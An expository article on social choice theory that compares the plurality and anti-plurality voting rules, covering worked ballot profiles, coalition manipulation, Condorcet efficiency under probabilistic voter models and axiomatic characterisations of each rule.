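# What the plurality and anti-plurality rules select and how each can be manipulated

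## The two rules and what it means to manipulate them

Plurality and anti-plurality are rules for electing one candidate out of several. Plurality elects the candidate whom the most voters rank first, and anti-plurality elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. Both are studied in social choice theory, which examines how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) dates the academic study of voting to 1770, when Jean-Charles de Borda built an example that cast doubt on plurality.

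Plurality is the most widely used rule in practice, as Fioravanti and Endriss (2025) note in *Voting with Partial Orders*. Much of the English-speaking world uses it to fill single-member seats, under the name first-past-the-post. Anti-plurality is mainly of interest to theorists. It is also called the "veto rule" and, in Baharad and Nitzan (2005), the "inverse plurality rule". In 1976 George A. W. Boehm sent several social choice theorists an essay proposing a related rule, which Electowiki's *Negative vote* describes as a modified plurality vote. Each voter supports or opposes one candidate, and the opposing votes are subtracted from the supporting ones. If every voter chose to oppose a candidate, the result would be the same as under anti-plurality.

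### Ballots, counts and scores

Suppose n voters each rank m candidates from best to worst, with no ties. Such a ranking is a linear order, and the list of all n rankings is a profile. A candidate's first-place count is the number of voters who rank that candidate first. The last-place count is the number who rank the candidate last, and each of those last places is a veto. Here is a profile with nine voters and three candidates:

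| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Plurality elects a, which has 4 first places to 3 for b and 2 for c. Anti-plurality elects b, which has no last places, while a has 5 and c has 4.

The same ballots also show which of any two candidates more voters prefer. Here b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2. A candidate who wins every head-to-head vote is the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed this standard in 1785. Candidate a loses to both rivals by 5 to 4, which makes a the Condorcet loser, yet plurality elects a. Some profiles have neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser. If three voters report a b c, b c a and c a b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1.

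Plurality and anti-plurality are both scoring rules. A scoring rule uses a score vector (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ) whose entries never increase from left to right and whose first entry is greater than its last. Each ballot gives s₁ points to its top candidate, s₂ to the next and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The Eurovision Song Contest and the Formula One championship work this way, with each Formula One race treated as a voter. Plurality uses the vector (1, 0, …, 0). Anti-plurality uses (1, …, 1, 0), so a candidate's total is the number of voters, n, minus the number who rank that candidate last.

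Borda's rule, which uses the evenly spaced vector (m−1, m−2, …, 1, 0), is the usual point of comparison. In the nine-voter profile, it gives 8 points to a, 12 to b and 7 to c, so it elects b.

Only the relative spacing of the scores matters, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the order of the totals. The documentation page *Positional Scoring Rules* for the voting software library pref_voting can therefore define anti-plurality by the vector (0, …, 0, −1). With three candidates, every scoring rule can be written as (1, λ, 0), as Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2019) explain in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*. Plurality has λ = 0, Borda's rule has λ = 1/2, and anti-plurality has λ = 1.

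In *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, Llamazares and Peña describe the rules for larger m in a way that keeps this picture. They count, for each k, the voters who place a candidate among their top k. Plurality compares candidates by the count for k = 1, anti-plurality by the count for k = m−1, and Borda's rule by the average of the counts from k = 1 to k = m−1.

### Mirror images

If every ballot in a profile is reversed, each last place becomes a first place, so the candidates who had the fewest last places now have the fewest first places. The anti-plurality winners of the original profile are therefore the plurality losers of the reversed one. In the nine-voter profile, b has no last places, so it has no first places after the reversal.

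The same relation holds between any scoring rule and its reverse. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), a paper on choosing among scoring rules, takes vectors with scores between 0 and 1 and defines the reverse by subtracting each score from 1 and writing the results in the opposite order. Plurality's (1, 0, …, 0) becomes (1, …, 1, 0), which is anti-plurality. The reason this works is short. A candidate in place k on a ballot stands in place m+1−k on the reversed ballot, so

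total under the reverse vector = n − total under the original vector on the reversed ballots.

The highest total on one side is therefore the lowest on the other. Borda's rule, with its scores rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, is its own reverse.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to committees of k members chosen from m candidates. The method reverses each ballot, applies a voting rule to pick m−k candidates, and elects the remaining k. When k = 1 and the rule picks the candidates with the most first places on the reversed ballots, the remaining candidate is the anti-plurality winner.

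When all voters reverse their rankings, a scoring rule's order of finish may not reverse. Llamazares and Peña prove that it does so at every profile only if the rule is its own reverse. Borda's rule always reverses its order, but plurality and anti-plurality can fail to when there are three or more candidates. They can even elect the same candidate before and after the reversal. In the nine-voter profile, a wins the plurality vote with 4 first places, then wins again with 5 after the reversal. *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015) notes that this can happen under both rules when the electorate is large enough. Under anti-plurality, it happens when every voter ranks b second of three, since b then has no last places before or after the reversal.

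Reversed ballots also explain why the two rules disagree. A ballot a b c and its reverse, c b a, cancel in every head-to-head vote and under Borda's rule, where each candidate gets two points from the pair. But plurality gives a and c one point each and b nothing, while anti-plurality gives b two points and the others one each. Saari showed that with three candidates, imbalances of this kind account for every difference between scoring rules. The nine-voter profile contains two reversed pairs. Removing them leaves two ballots a b c and three ballots b c a, on which both rules elect b.

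With two candidates, the two rules agree. A voter who does not rank candidate a first ranks a last, so both rules have the score vector (1, 0) and both are majority votes.

### Ties

Three voters who report a b c, b c a and c a b give every candidate one first place and one last place, so both rules produce a three-way tie. Anti-plurality is especially prone to ties when there are few voters. If five voters choose among eight candidates, at least three candidates receive no last-place votes and tie for the win.

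A set of tied winners is sometimes an acceptable result. When the electorate needs exactly one winner, theorists usually break ties with an order of the candidates fixed before the vote, such as alphabetical order, and the tied candidate highest in that order wins. Zwicker (2016) notes in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* that the voting rule then no longer treats all candidates equally. A lottery avoids this problem, but a voter considering a misreport then has to compare probabilities of winning instead of winners. The examples below break ties alphabetically unless stated otherwise.

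### Manipulation

A ballot is sincere if it gives the voter's true ranking. A voter or coalition manipulates an election by misreporting their rankings so that the winner is someone they all truly prefer to the candidate who would win if everyone voted sincerely. This definition is restricted to cases where everyone else votes sincerely. Pritchard and Wilson state in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* that the other voters are naive and that nobody responds with a counter-move.

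Under plurality, a coalition of two can manipulate at the nine-voter profile:

- Sincere first-place counts: a 4, b 3, c 2. Candidate a wins.
- The two voters whose true ranking is c b a report b c a.
- New first-place counts: a 4, b 5, c 0. Candidate b wins, and both voters prefer b to a.

For anti-plurality, take five voters: two with the ranking a b c, two with b a c and one with a c b.

- Sincere last-place counts: a 0, b 1, c 4. Candidate a wins.
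- The two voters whose true ranking is b a c report b c a.
- New last-place counts: a 2, b 1, c 2. Candidate b wins, and both voters prefer b to a.

The plurality voters backed their second choice because their favourite had no chance of winning. The anti-plurality voters kept their favourite, b, on top and moved their second choice, a, to the bottom because b had to overtake a.

Neither profile can be manipulated under the other rule. At the nine-voter profile, anti-plurality elects b. Four voters prefer a to b, but a has five vetoes from other voters, and these four can give b at most four. Two voters prefer c to b, but c has four vetoes, and they can give b at most two. At the five-voter profile, plurality elects a with three first places, and the two dissatisfied voters cannot outvote the other three. So each rule can be safe at a profile where the other can be manipulated.

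In both examples, one member of the coalition acting alone would achieve only a tie between a and b. Alphabetical tie-breaking would then keep a as the winner, whereas an order that lists b ahead of a would let the voter succeed. Zwicker observes that if only a change from one outright winner to another counts, no single voter can manipulate plurality, since the best that voter can do is lift a preferred candidate into a tie. The same is true of anti-plurality, because a voter who prefers y to the winner x is not vetoing y to begin with and can add at most one veto to x. What a single voter can do under these rules therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule.

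For each losing candidate y, Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy consider the largest possible coalition, everyone who prefers y to the winner. If some smaller group of these voters could make y win, the full group could too, because its extra members can still vote sincerely. Checking these m−1 coalitions is therefore enough to determine whether a profile is manipulable.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open

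No choice of score vector prevents manipulation. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a rule always returns a single winner, can elect at least three different candidates and is not a dictatorship, then at some profile a single voter can gain by misreporting. A dictatorship is a rule under which one particular voter's favourite always wins. With a fixed tie-breaking order and three or more candidates, plurality and anti-plurality both meet these conditions, so each can be manipulated at some profile. A majority vote between two candidates cannot be manipulated, since the only possible misreport is a vote for the candidate one likes less.

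The theorem covers only rules that always choose a single winner, and Zwicker describes a later result by Duggan and Schwartz that limits what allowing ties can achieve. Suppose a rule for three or more candidates treats all voters alike and gives every candidate some chance of winning outright. If no voter can gain by misreporting, whether that voter judges a set of tied winners by its best member or by its worst, then the winners must always include every candidate whom anyone ranks first. In a large electorate, that could be nearly the whole field.

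Gibbard and Satterthwaite established that a manipulable profile exists. Their theorem holds whether a rule is manipulable at one profile among billions or at almost all of them. Pritchard and Wilson ask which rules are least manipulable and hold that there is no absolute answer, because the ranking depends on how voters behave and on what one measures. A common measure is the manipulability rate, the share of profiles at which some coalition can manipulate. Another is the size of the smallest coalition that can succeed, which separates rules that two voters can manipulate from rules that require an organised campaign.

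Either measure depends on how likely each profile is assumed to be, and most papers use one of two models. Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently draws one of the m! possible rankings with equal probability. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every way of dividing the n voters among the m! rankings is equally likely.

IAC puts more weight than IC on electorates that lean one way, even with two voters and three candidates. IC gives 36 equally likely pairs of ballots, of which 6 are unanimous, so the probability of unanimity is one in six. IAC ignores who cast which ballot and gives 21 equally likely divisions, again with 6 unanimous, so the probability rises to two in seven.

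IC produces close races. Pritchard and Wilson show that as n grows, a typical candidate's total grows in proportion to n, but the gaps between candidates grow only in proportion to √n. Where manipulation is possible at all, a coalition of the order of √n voters is therefore typically enough. Exact ties also become rare as n grows, so the tie-breaking order matters mainly in small electorates.

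## Counting the same ballots both ways

The two profiles below have 100 voters each. In both, plurality elects A and anti-plurality elects B. Head-to-head votes favour B in the first profile and A in the second.

| Profile | Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | A | B | C |
| 1 | 35 | C | B | A |
| 1 | 25 | B | C | A |
| 2 | 70 | A | B | C |
| 2 | 30 | B | C | A |

The counts are:

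| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, first places | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Profile 1, last places | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Profile 2, first places | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Profile 2, last places | 30 | 0 | 70 |

In Profile 1, A wins the plurality vote with 40 first places. The other 60 voters all rank A last, but they split their first places between B and C. Head to head, A loses to both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 65 to 35. Plurality therefore elects A, the Condorcet loser, while anti-plurality elects B, the Condorcet winner. The plurality ranking (A, C, B) is the reverse of the majority ranking (B, C, A).

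Borda's original example against plurality has the same form. In the version given in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026), eight of 21 voters report A B C, seven report B C A and six report C B A. Candidate A wins with eight first places, although the other 13 voters rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

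In Profile 2, A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 70 to 30. Plurality elects A. Anti-plurality elects B because 30 voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Only those 30 voters, who prefer B to A, affect how anti-plurality compares the two, since the 70 who prefer A to B rank neither last. Under plurality, a ballot affects the comparison between two candidates only if it ranks one of them first, so in Profile 1 the 35 voters with the ranking C B A don't affect the comparison between A and B.

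Scoring rules between plurality and anti-plurality give 1 point for a first place, λ for a second and 0 for a third. In Profile 1, the totals are 40 for A, 25 + 75λ for B and 35 + 25λ for C. All three equal 40 when λ = 1/5, so A wins below that value and B wins above it. In Profile 2, A has 70 points and B has 30 + 70λ, so A wins until λ reaches 4/7. Borda's rule, with λ = 1/2, elects the Condorcet winner in both profiles.

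All these counts take the ballots as sincere. In each profile, a coalition could overturn one of the two results by misreporting.

### Guarantees for the winner

The first-place counts of the m candidates add up to n, so their average is n/m. The highest count is at least the average, so at least n/m voters rank a plurality winner first. The last-place counts also add up to n, and the lowest is at most the average, so at most n/m voters rank an anti-plurality winner last. With 100 voters and three candidates, at least 34 voters rank a plurality winner first, and at most 33 rank an anti-plurality winner last.

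Each guarantee covers only one end of the ballot. Everyone who does not rank the plurality winner first may rank that candidate last, so with ten candidates and 100 voters, a candidate can win with 11 first places and 89 last places. An anti-plurality winner may have no first places. A candidate whom all 100 voters rank ninth out of ten wins outright if each of the other nine is last on at least one ballot.

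As the number of candidates grows, n/m shrinks. This weakens the guarantee for plurality, because a candidate can win with fewer supporters. The guarantee for anti-plurality becomes numerically stronger, because fewer voters can rank the winner last, but last place is also a smaller share of each ballot. With ten candidates, anti-plurality treats a voter's second-worst candidate the same as the favourite.

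### Majorities in choice and in elimination

If more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, plurality elects that candidate, because no rival can have as many first places. In 1992 the economist Dominique Lepelley proved that plurality is the only scoring rule with this property. Heckelman (2020) gives a new proof in *Characterizing plurality using the majoritarian condition*.

A simple family of profiles shows why every other scoring rule fails. Rescale the scores so that a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, and let s₂ be the score for second place. Suppose a share p of the voters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. Per voter, A scores p and B scores ps₂ + 1 − p. Candidate B is ahead whenever

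p < 1/(2 − s₂).

If s₂ is above 0, the right-hand side is above one half, so A can lose even when a majority ranks A first. If s₂ is 0, all the scores below it are also 0, and the rule is plurality. With three candidates, Borda's rule has a threshold of two thirds. Anti-plurality has a threshold of 1, so a candidate can lose even when nearly every voter ranks it first. If 99 voters report A B C and one reports B C A, C gets 99 vetoes, A gets one and B gets none, so B wins.

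Heckelman's proof relies on the fact that a rule that respects majorities must elect a lone voter's favourite. Anti-plurality fails this test because a single ballot ties every candidate except the one ranked last. Rules that pass it may respect majorities in small groups, and Heckelman works out how large those groups can be. One of his cases, positive/negative voting, combines the two counts by adding a point for each first place and subtracting one for each last place. With more than three candidates, it differs from Borda's rule and respects majorities over a wider range of group sizes.

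Plurality can elect a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last, as Profile 1 shows. Anti-plurality cannot, because at most n/m voters rank its winner last, which is never more than half. Llamazares and Peña found that a scoring rule with scores running from 1 to 0 never elects such a candidate if and only if its scores add up to at least m/2.

The condition follows from comparing a candidate's score with the average. A candidate whom most voters rank last scores less than n/2, even if every other voter ranks that candidate first. If the scores on one ballot add up to at least m/2, the n ballots give the m candidates an average of at least n/2 points, so another candidate must score higher. If they add up to less, the other candidates' points can be spread evenly enough for that candidate to win. The sum is m − 1 for anti-plurality, m/2 for Borda's rule and 1 for plurality. Llamazares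 and Peña calculate a sum of 4.04 for Formula One, below the 11 required for the 22 drivers of 2013, so in principle a driver who came last in most of the races could have won the championship.

Plurality thus respects majorities in choice, and anti-plurality respects them in elimination. Sanver (2002), in *Scoring rules cannot respect majority in choice and elimination simultaneously*, proves that no scoring rule does both. For rules with a fixed score vector, this already follows from Lepelley's theorem, because plurality is the only such rule that respects majorities in choice, and it does not respect them in elimination. Sanver's result also covers rules whose scores change with the number of voters.

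### Dominated candidates and ties

Candidate A dominates candidate B if every voter prefers A to B. A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never elects a dominated candidate. Plurality is Pareto-optimal because no voter ranks a dominated candidate first.

Anti-plurality can elect a dominated candidate, one whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. If 100 voters all report B A C, neither A nor B receives a veto, so they tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects A although everyone prefers B. Llamazares and Peña show, however, that under any scoring rule a dominated candidate can win only in a tie with the candidate who dominates it. Under anti-plurality, this is because nobody ranks the dominating candidate last, so the dominated one can at best match its count of zero vetoes. Whether a dominated candidate wins outright therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule, and a fixed order of the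 candidates does not prevent this.

Because n voters can veto at most n candidates, anti-plurality can pick a single winner from m candidates only if there are at least m − 1 voters.

Anti-plurality often fails to select a single winner when there are few voters. If a committee of three chooses among four candidates, anti-plurality gives one winner only when the members veto three different candidates. Under impartial culture (IC), this has a probability of (4 × 3 × 2)/4³ = 3/8, so ties occur with probability 5/8. Plurality gives a tie only when the members have three different favourites, which has a probability of 3/8.

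### How often each rule elects the Condorcet winner

No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner, and Borda's rule is the only one that never elects the Condorcet loser. Anti-plurality can elect the Condorcet loser too. Reversing every ballot in Profile 1 gives 40 voters with C B A, 35 with A B C and 25 with A C B. A is ranked first by 60 voters, and B loses to A by 60 to 40 and to C by 65 to 35. But B has the fewest last places, with 25 compared with 40 for A and 35 for C, so anti-plurality elects B.

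The usual way to compare these risks is to calculate how often they occur in a model electorate. A rule's Condorcet efficiency is the probability that it elects the Condorcet winner, given that there is one. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (Schürmann, 2011) sets out the calculation for plurality under IAC. With three candidates, six numbers describe how the voters are divided, one for each ranking. Four inequalities define the divisions in which A is the Condorcet winner but B wins the plurality vote: A beats B, A beats C, and B has more first places than each of the other two. In a large electorate, the probability of this event is the share of possible divisions that satisfy all four. Across all pairs of candidates, plurality fails to elect a Condorcet winner when there is one with probability 16/135, so its efficiency is 119/135.

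*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) uses the same method to confirm results that William Gehrlein and Lepelley derived by hand, and adds new ones. The limit is 17/27 for anti-plurality and 41/45 for Borda's rule. *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (Bruns, Ichim and Söger, 2017) and *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (Bruns and Ichim, 2021) extend the calculations to elections with more candidates. The table gives limits for large electorates under IAC, each given that a Condorcet winner or loser exists.

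| | Plurality | Anti-plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elects Condorcet winner, 3 candidates | 88.1% | 63.0% | 91.1% |
| Elects Condorcet winner, 5 candidates | 61.4% | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| Elects Condorcet loser, 3 candidates | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0 |
| Elects Condorcet loser, 4 candidates | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Elects Condorcet loser, 5 candidates | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0 |

With three candidates, the exact limiting probability of electing the Condorcet loser, when one exists, is 4/135 under plurality and 17/540 under anti-plurality. A Condorcet loser exists with probability 15/16, so the overall probabilities are 1/36 and 17/576. The two rules elect the Condorcet loser almost equally often, but plurality elects the Condorcet winner far more often.

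The joint results are useful to someone who has counted a set of ballots both ways and found two different winners. Wilson and Pritchard calculate that plurality and anti-plurality elect the same candidate with probability 113/216, or 52%. When they do, every other three-candidate scoring rule elects that candidate too, because each candidate's total changes in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1, and a candidate who leads at both ends leads all the way. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner in 3,437 of every 6,480 cases where there is one. Combining this with the separate efficiencies gives:

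- both rules elect the Condorcet winner: 53.0%
- only plurality does: 35.1%
- only anti-plurality does: 9.9%
- neither does: 1.9%

Under IAC, disagreements like the one in Profile 2 are about three and a half times as common as those like the one in Profile 1.

### How much depends on the model

Plurality's advantage disappears under IC. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2014), in *The Condorcet Efficiency Advantage that Voter Indifference Gives to Approval Voting*, cite an early finding that plurality and anti-plurality have the same Condorcet efficiency in large three-candidate elections under IC. That efficiency is about 76%, compared with about 90% for Borda's rule. When a Condorcet loser exists, plurality and anti-plurality each elect it about 3.7% of the time.

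The equality arises because, under IC, the gaps between candidates become normally distributed as n grows, so only their variances and correlations matter. Under both plurality and anti-plurality, a random voter adds 1, 0 or −1 to A's lead over B with equal probability. This lead also has the same correlations with the head-to-head margins under either rule. In the limit, the two rules therefore reflect the majority's opinion equally well.

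Plurality does better under IAC because IAC makes lopsided electorates more likely. As n grows, the probability that some candidate has more than half the first places approaches 9/16 under IAC. Under IC it falls to zero, because each candidate's share of the first places approaches one third. A candidate with such a majority is always the Condorcet winner, and plurality always elects that candidate. Anti-plurality benefits less from lopsided electorates. One candidate is just as likely to have more than half the last places, but ruling out that candidate still leaves two others to choose from.

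Neither model is meant to describe real voters. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, point out that both give the two candidates in any pair equal support on average, which exaggerates the frequency of majority cycles. They defend the models as a way to show that extreme paradoxes should be rare. They also describe IAC as draws from an urn that starts with one ball of a different colour for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour, so later voters tend to resemble earlier ones. Under IC, each voter returns only the ball they drew.

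Results vary more in real elections than in either model. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 88% of the elections that had one, the same rate as Borda's rule. Plurality's rate was at least 95% in datasets where the voters largely agreed, but 46% in a collection of city rankings. An average over many elections may therefore be a poor guide to any one kind of election.

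*The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* considers large elections with three candidates in which only some of the electorate votes. As turnout approaches zero, the chance of electing the whole electorate's Condorcet winner and the chance of electing its Condorcet loser both approach one in three, the same as picking a candidate at random.

Among scoring rules, the risk of electing the Condorcet loser falls as the scores approach Borda's. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations for 101 voters and three candidates in which the probability is 4.7% under plurality and 4.5% under anti-plurality, but only 0.1% when λ is 0.4 or 0.6. Although these figures show which rules are safer on average, Doi and Nakamura prove that for any two scoring rules other than Borda's, there is a profile where only the first elects the Condorcet loser and another where only the second does. This holds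 even if one rule is plurality and the other is as close to Borda's as one likes.

### More candidates

A Condorcet winner is less likely to exist when there are more candidates. Under IAC, the probability that one exists falls from 93.8% with three candidates to 83.8% with four and 75.3% with five. Plurality's efficiency falls from 88.1% with three candidates to 74.3% with four and 61.4% with five. Anti-plurality's efficiency falls less, from 63.0% with three candidates to 50.9% with five, so plurality's lead shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 10. Borda's rule loses about 6 points over the same range.

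A runoff between the top two candidates recovers much of the loss. Bruns and Ichim find that with five candidates, it raises plurality's efficiency to 83.2% and anti-plurality's to 77.5%.

The probability of electing the Condorcet loser falls as candidates are added, and stays slightly higher under anti-plurality than under plurality. With four candidates, it is 2.379% under anti-plurality and 2.268% under plurality. Bruns and colleagues get the anti-plurality figures by reversing the ballots, which turns a Condorcet loser who wins under anti-plurality into a Condorcet winner who finishes last under plurality.

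### Single-peaked preferences

In many elections, the candidates can be placed on a line, for example from left to right or from a low tax rate to a high one. Preferences are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite point on the line and likes candidates less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three candidates, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. Profiles 1 and 2 are both single-peaked, with B in the middle.

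Under this restriction, anti-plurality elects the middle candidate, who has no last places, unless one of the other two also has none and ties. This holds whether most voters want B or, as in Profile 2, 70% of them want A. At least half the voters rank the same end candidate last, and they all prefer the middle candidate to that one, so the middle candidate is never the Condorcet loser. Anti-plurality therefore never elects the Condorcet loser here, but plurality can. *Scoring Rules and Preference Restrictions* (Kamwa and Valognes, 2017) cites a probability of this that rises from 1.90% with nine voters to 2.78% in the limit, when all single-peaked divisions of the voters are equally likely.

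The Condorcet efficiency of anti-plurality is also easy to calculate in this model, where only four rankings remain: A B C, B A C, B C A and C B A. Candidate B loses to A only if more than half the voters report A B C, and to C only if more than half report C B A. In the limit, each of these events has a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, so B is the Condorcet winner three quarters of the time. Anti-plurality elects B because no voter ranks B last, so its efficiency is also three quarters. A similar calculation gives 31/36, or 86%, for plurality. The gap between the two rules is smaller than it is without single-peakedness.

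Under the opposite restriction, there is one candidate whom nobody ranks first. Kamwa and Valognes give the example of residents deciding where to put a garden, a stadium and a nuclear plant, where nobody's first choice is to live near the plant. With three candidates, the other two then share all the first places, so unless they tie, the plurality winner has more than half of them and is the Condorcet winner. Anti-plurality can still elect the Condorcet loser, as it does in the reversed version of Profile 1. Both rules can elect the Condorcet loser when there is instead one candidate whom nobody ranks in the middle.

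With four or more candidates on a line and single-peaked preferences, anti-plurality always produces a tie. Every voter ranks one of the two end candidates last, so the candidates between them receive no vetoes. At least m − 2 candidates therefore tie for the win, however many people vote, and the winner depends on the tie-breaking rule.

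## Choosing a rule by the principles it obeys

How often a rule elects the Condorcet winner depends on the assumed electorate. Social choice theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet at every profile. A characterisation is a proof that only one rule, or one family of rules, meets a given list of axioms. Anyone who accepts the whole list must therefore accept that rule, or one from that family.

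Unless stated otherwise, the theorems below concern rules that give a result for every finite electorate and may return several tied winners. Tie-breaking comes afterwards, because a rule that broke ties by a fixed order of the candidates would violate neutrality, one of the axioms.

### Four axioms for the scoring rules

J. H. Smith in 1973 and H. P. Young in 1975 proved that the scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy four axioms:

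- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if the candidates swap names on every ballot, the winners swap names in the same way.
- Reinforcement: if two separate electorates share some winners, exactly those shared winners win when the electorates merge.
- Continuity: if enough copies of one electorate join a second electorate, only winners of the first can win. The second group may break a tie among them but cannot bring in anyone else.

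In this theorem, a score vector can be any list of numbers. It may give every place the same score, so that every candidate always wins, or give last place the most points. The additional axioms that lead to plurality or anti-plurality exclude such rules.

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because a candidate's total in the merged electorate is the sum of their totals in the two separate ones. A candidate with the highest total in both electorates therefore has the highest total in the merged one, and any candidate who trails them in either electorate finishes behind them. The hard part of the theorem is proving the converse, that only scoring rules satisfy all four axioms.

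Anonymity, neutrality and continuity are mild. Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, groups them as "standardness", because all the commonly studied methods of combining rankings satisfy them. Reinforcement excludes much more. It sounds reasonable: if a wins in both halves of a city, a should win in the whole city. But it conflicts with always electing the Condorcet winner, as two groups of voters show:

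| Group | Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | a | b | c |
| 1 | 2 | b | a | c |
| 2 | 2 | a | c | b |
| 2 | 2 | c | b | a |
| 2 | 2 | b | a | c |

In group 1, a is the Condorcet winner. In group 2, renaming a as c, c as b and b as a produces the same set of ballots, so anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie. If group 1 elects a alone, then a is the only winner the groups share, and reinforcement makes a the sole winner among all eleven voters. But b beats a by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4 in the combined group, so b is the Condorcet winner. Anyone who insists on electing the Condorcet winner must therefore reject reinforcement, and cannot use the theorems below that rely on it.

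Continuity matters less, but Young showed that without it the other three axioms also allow composite scoring rules, which apply one score vector and then use others in turn to break any remaining ties. Suppose the rule is plurality with ties broken by Borda's rule, and two voters report a b c and b c a. Candidates a and b each have one first place, and b wins the tie-break by 3 points to 2. If there are a million such pairs and one more voter who reports a b c, then a leads by one first place and wins, so the added voter changes the result that the other two million would have produced.

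### Plurality from dominated candidates

In 1978 Richelson added a fifth axiom, reduction, and proved that only plurality satisfies all five. Reduction requires that deleting a dominated candidate leaves the winners unchanged.

Three voters are enough to show how reduction restricts the scores. If they report a b c, b c a and c a b, all three candidates tie. Now let d enter the race directly below a on every ballot:

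| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a | d |
| 3 | c | a | d | b |

Since a dominates d, reduction requires a, b and c to remain tied. Candidate a is ranked first, second and third, once each; b is ranked first, third and fourth; and c is ranked first, second and fourth. Their total scores are equal only if second, third and fourth place are all worth the same number of points. A lone voter's favourite dominates every other candidate and must win once the others are removed, so first place must be worth more and the rule is plurality.

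Ching proved in 1996 that Richelson's theorem doesn't need continuity. Without continuity, the rule might be a composite, which uses a sequence of score vectors to break ties. But the argument above applies to every vector in the sequence, so each one scores candidates only by their first-place counts, and the later vectors cannot break a tie that the first leaves.

Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, uses this argument to show that a weaker axiom is enough. The result has to stay the same only when the dominated newcomer sits directly below the same candidate on every ballot, as d does here. Goto also shows that Borda's rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement but fails this axiom. If two voters report x y and three report y x, Borda's rule elects y. When a newcomer enters directly below x on every ballot, x gets 7 points to 6 for y and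 wins. (Goto's "inverse plurality rule" elects the candidate whom the most voters rank last. It is not the rule that Baharad and Nitzan call by that name.)

### Plurality from first places alone

Reduction compares elections with different sets of candidates. Yeh avoided such comparisons in 2008 with the tops-only axiom, which requires the result to depend only on whom each voter ranks first. Yeh's other axioms were anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and efficiency, which prohibits electing a dominated candidate. *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule* (Gassi and Steffen, 2024) describes the five axioms as independent, meaning that none follows from the others.

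*A characterization of the plurality rule* (Sekiguchi, 2012) replaces efficiency with faithfulness, which requires only that a lone voter's favourite wins alone. Efficiency implies faithfulness, because a lone voter's favourite dominates every other candidate. Faithfulness does not directly restrict the outcome when there are more voters, so the proof, which has three steps, must extend it from one voter to many.

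Start by sorting the voters into layers. The first layer takes one voter for each candidate who has a first place, the next takes one for each candidate who has another first place left, and so on. The nine-voter profile in the first section has first-place counts of 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, which gives four layers:

| Layer | First choices of its voters |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, c |
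| 3 | a, b |
| 4 | a |

Call the candidates who appear in a layer its members.

1. *The members of a layer win or lose together.* Each has exactly one first place, so swapping the names of two members leaves the first-place counts unchanged. By tops-only and anonymity, the result is also unchanged. By neutrality, either both members win or neither does.

2. *Nobody else wins in that layer.* Suppose y is not a member but is among the winners. Add one voter who ranks y first. By faithfulness, this voter alone would elect y and nobody else, so reinforcement makes y the sole winner of the enlarged layer. But y now has one first place, like each of the original members, and step 1 says they must all win or lose together. This is a contradiction, so the layer elects exactly its members.

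3. *The last layer decides.* Every layer contains all the members of the next one. The only candidates who belong to every layer are therefore the members of the last. By reinforcement, the full electorate elects exactly these, and they are the candidates with the most first places.

In the example, the layers elect {a, b, c}, {a, b, c}, {a, b} and {a}, so the nine voters elect a. The proof does not need continuity, because a tops-only rule has no information to break a tie in first places.

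### Routes to anti-plurality

Barberà and Dutta characterised anti-plurality in 1982, in work on cautious voters. They used anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, monotonicity and top-invariance. Top-invariance means that the result doesn't change when a voter reorders the candidates ranked above a winner. In 2000, Merlin and Naeve published a counterpart for plurality that uses bottom-invariance, which concerns the candidates ranked below a winner.

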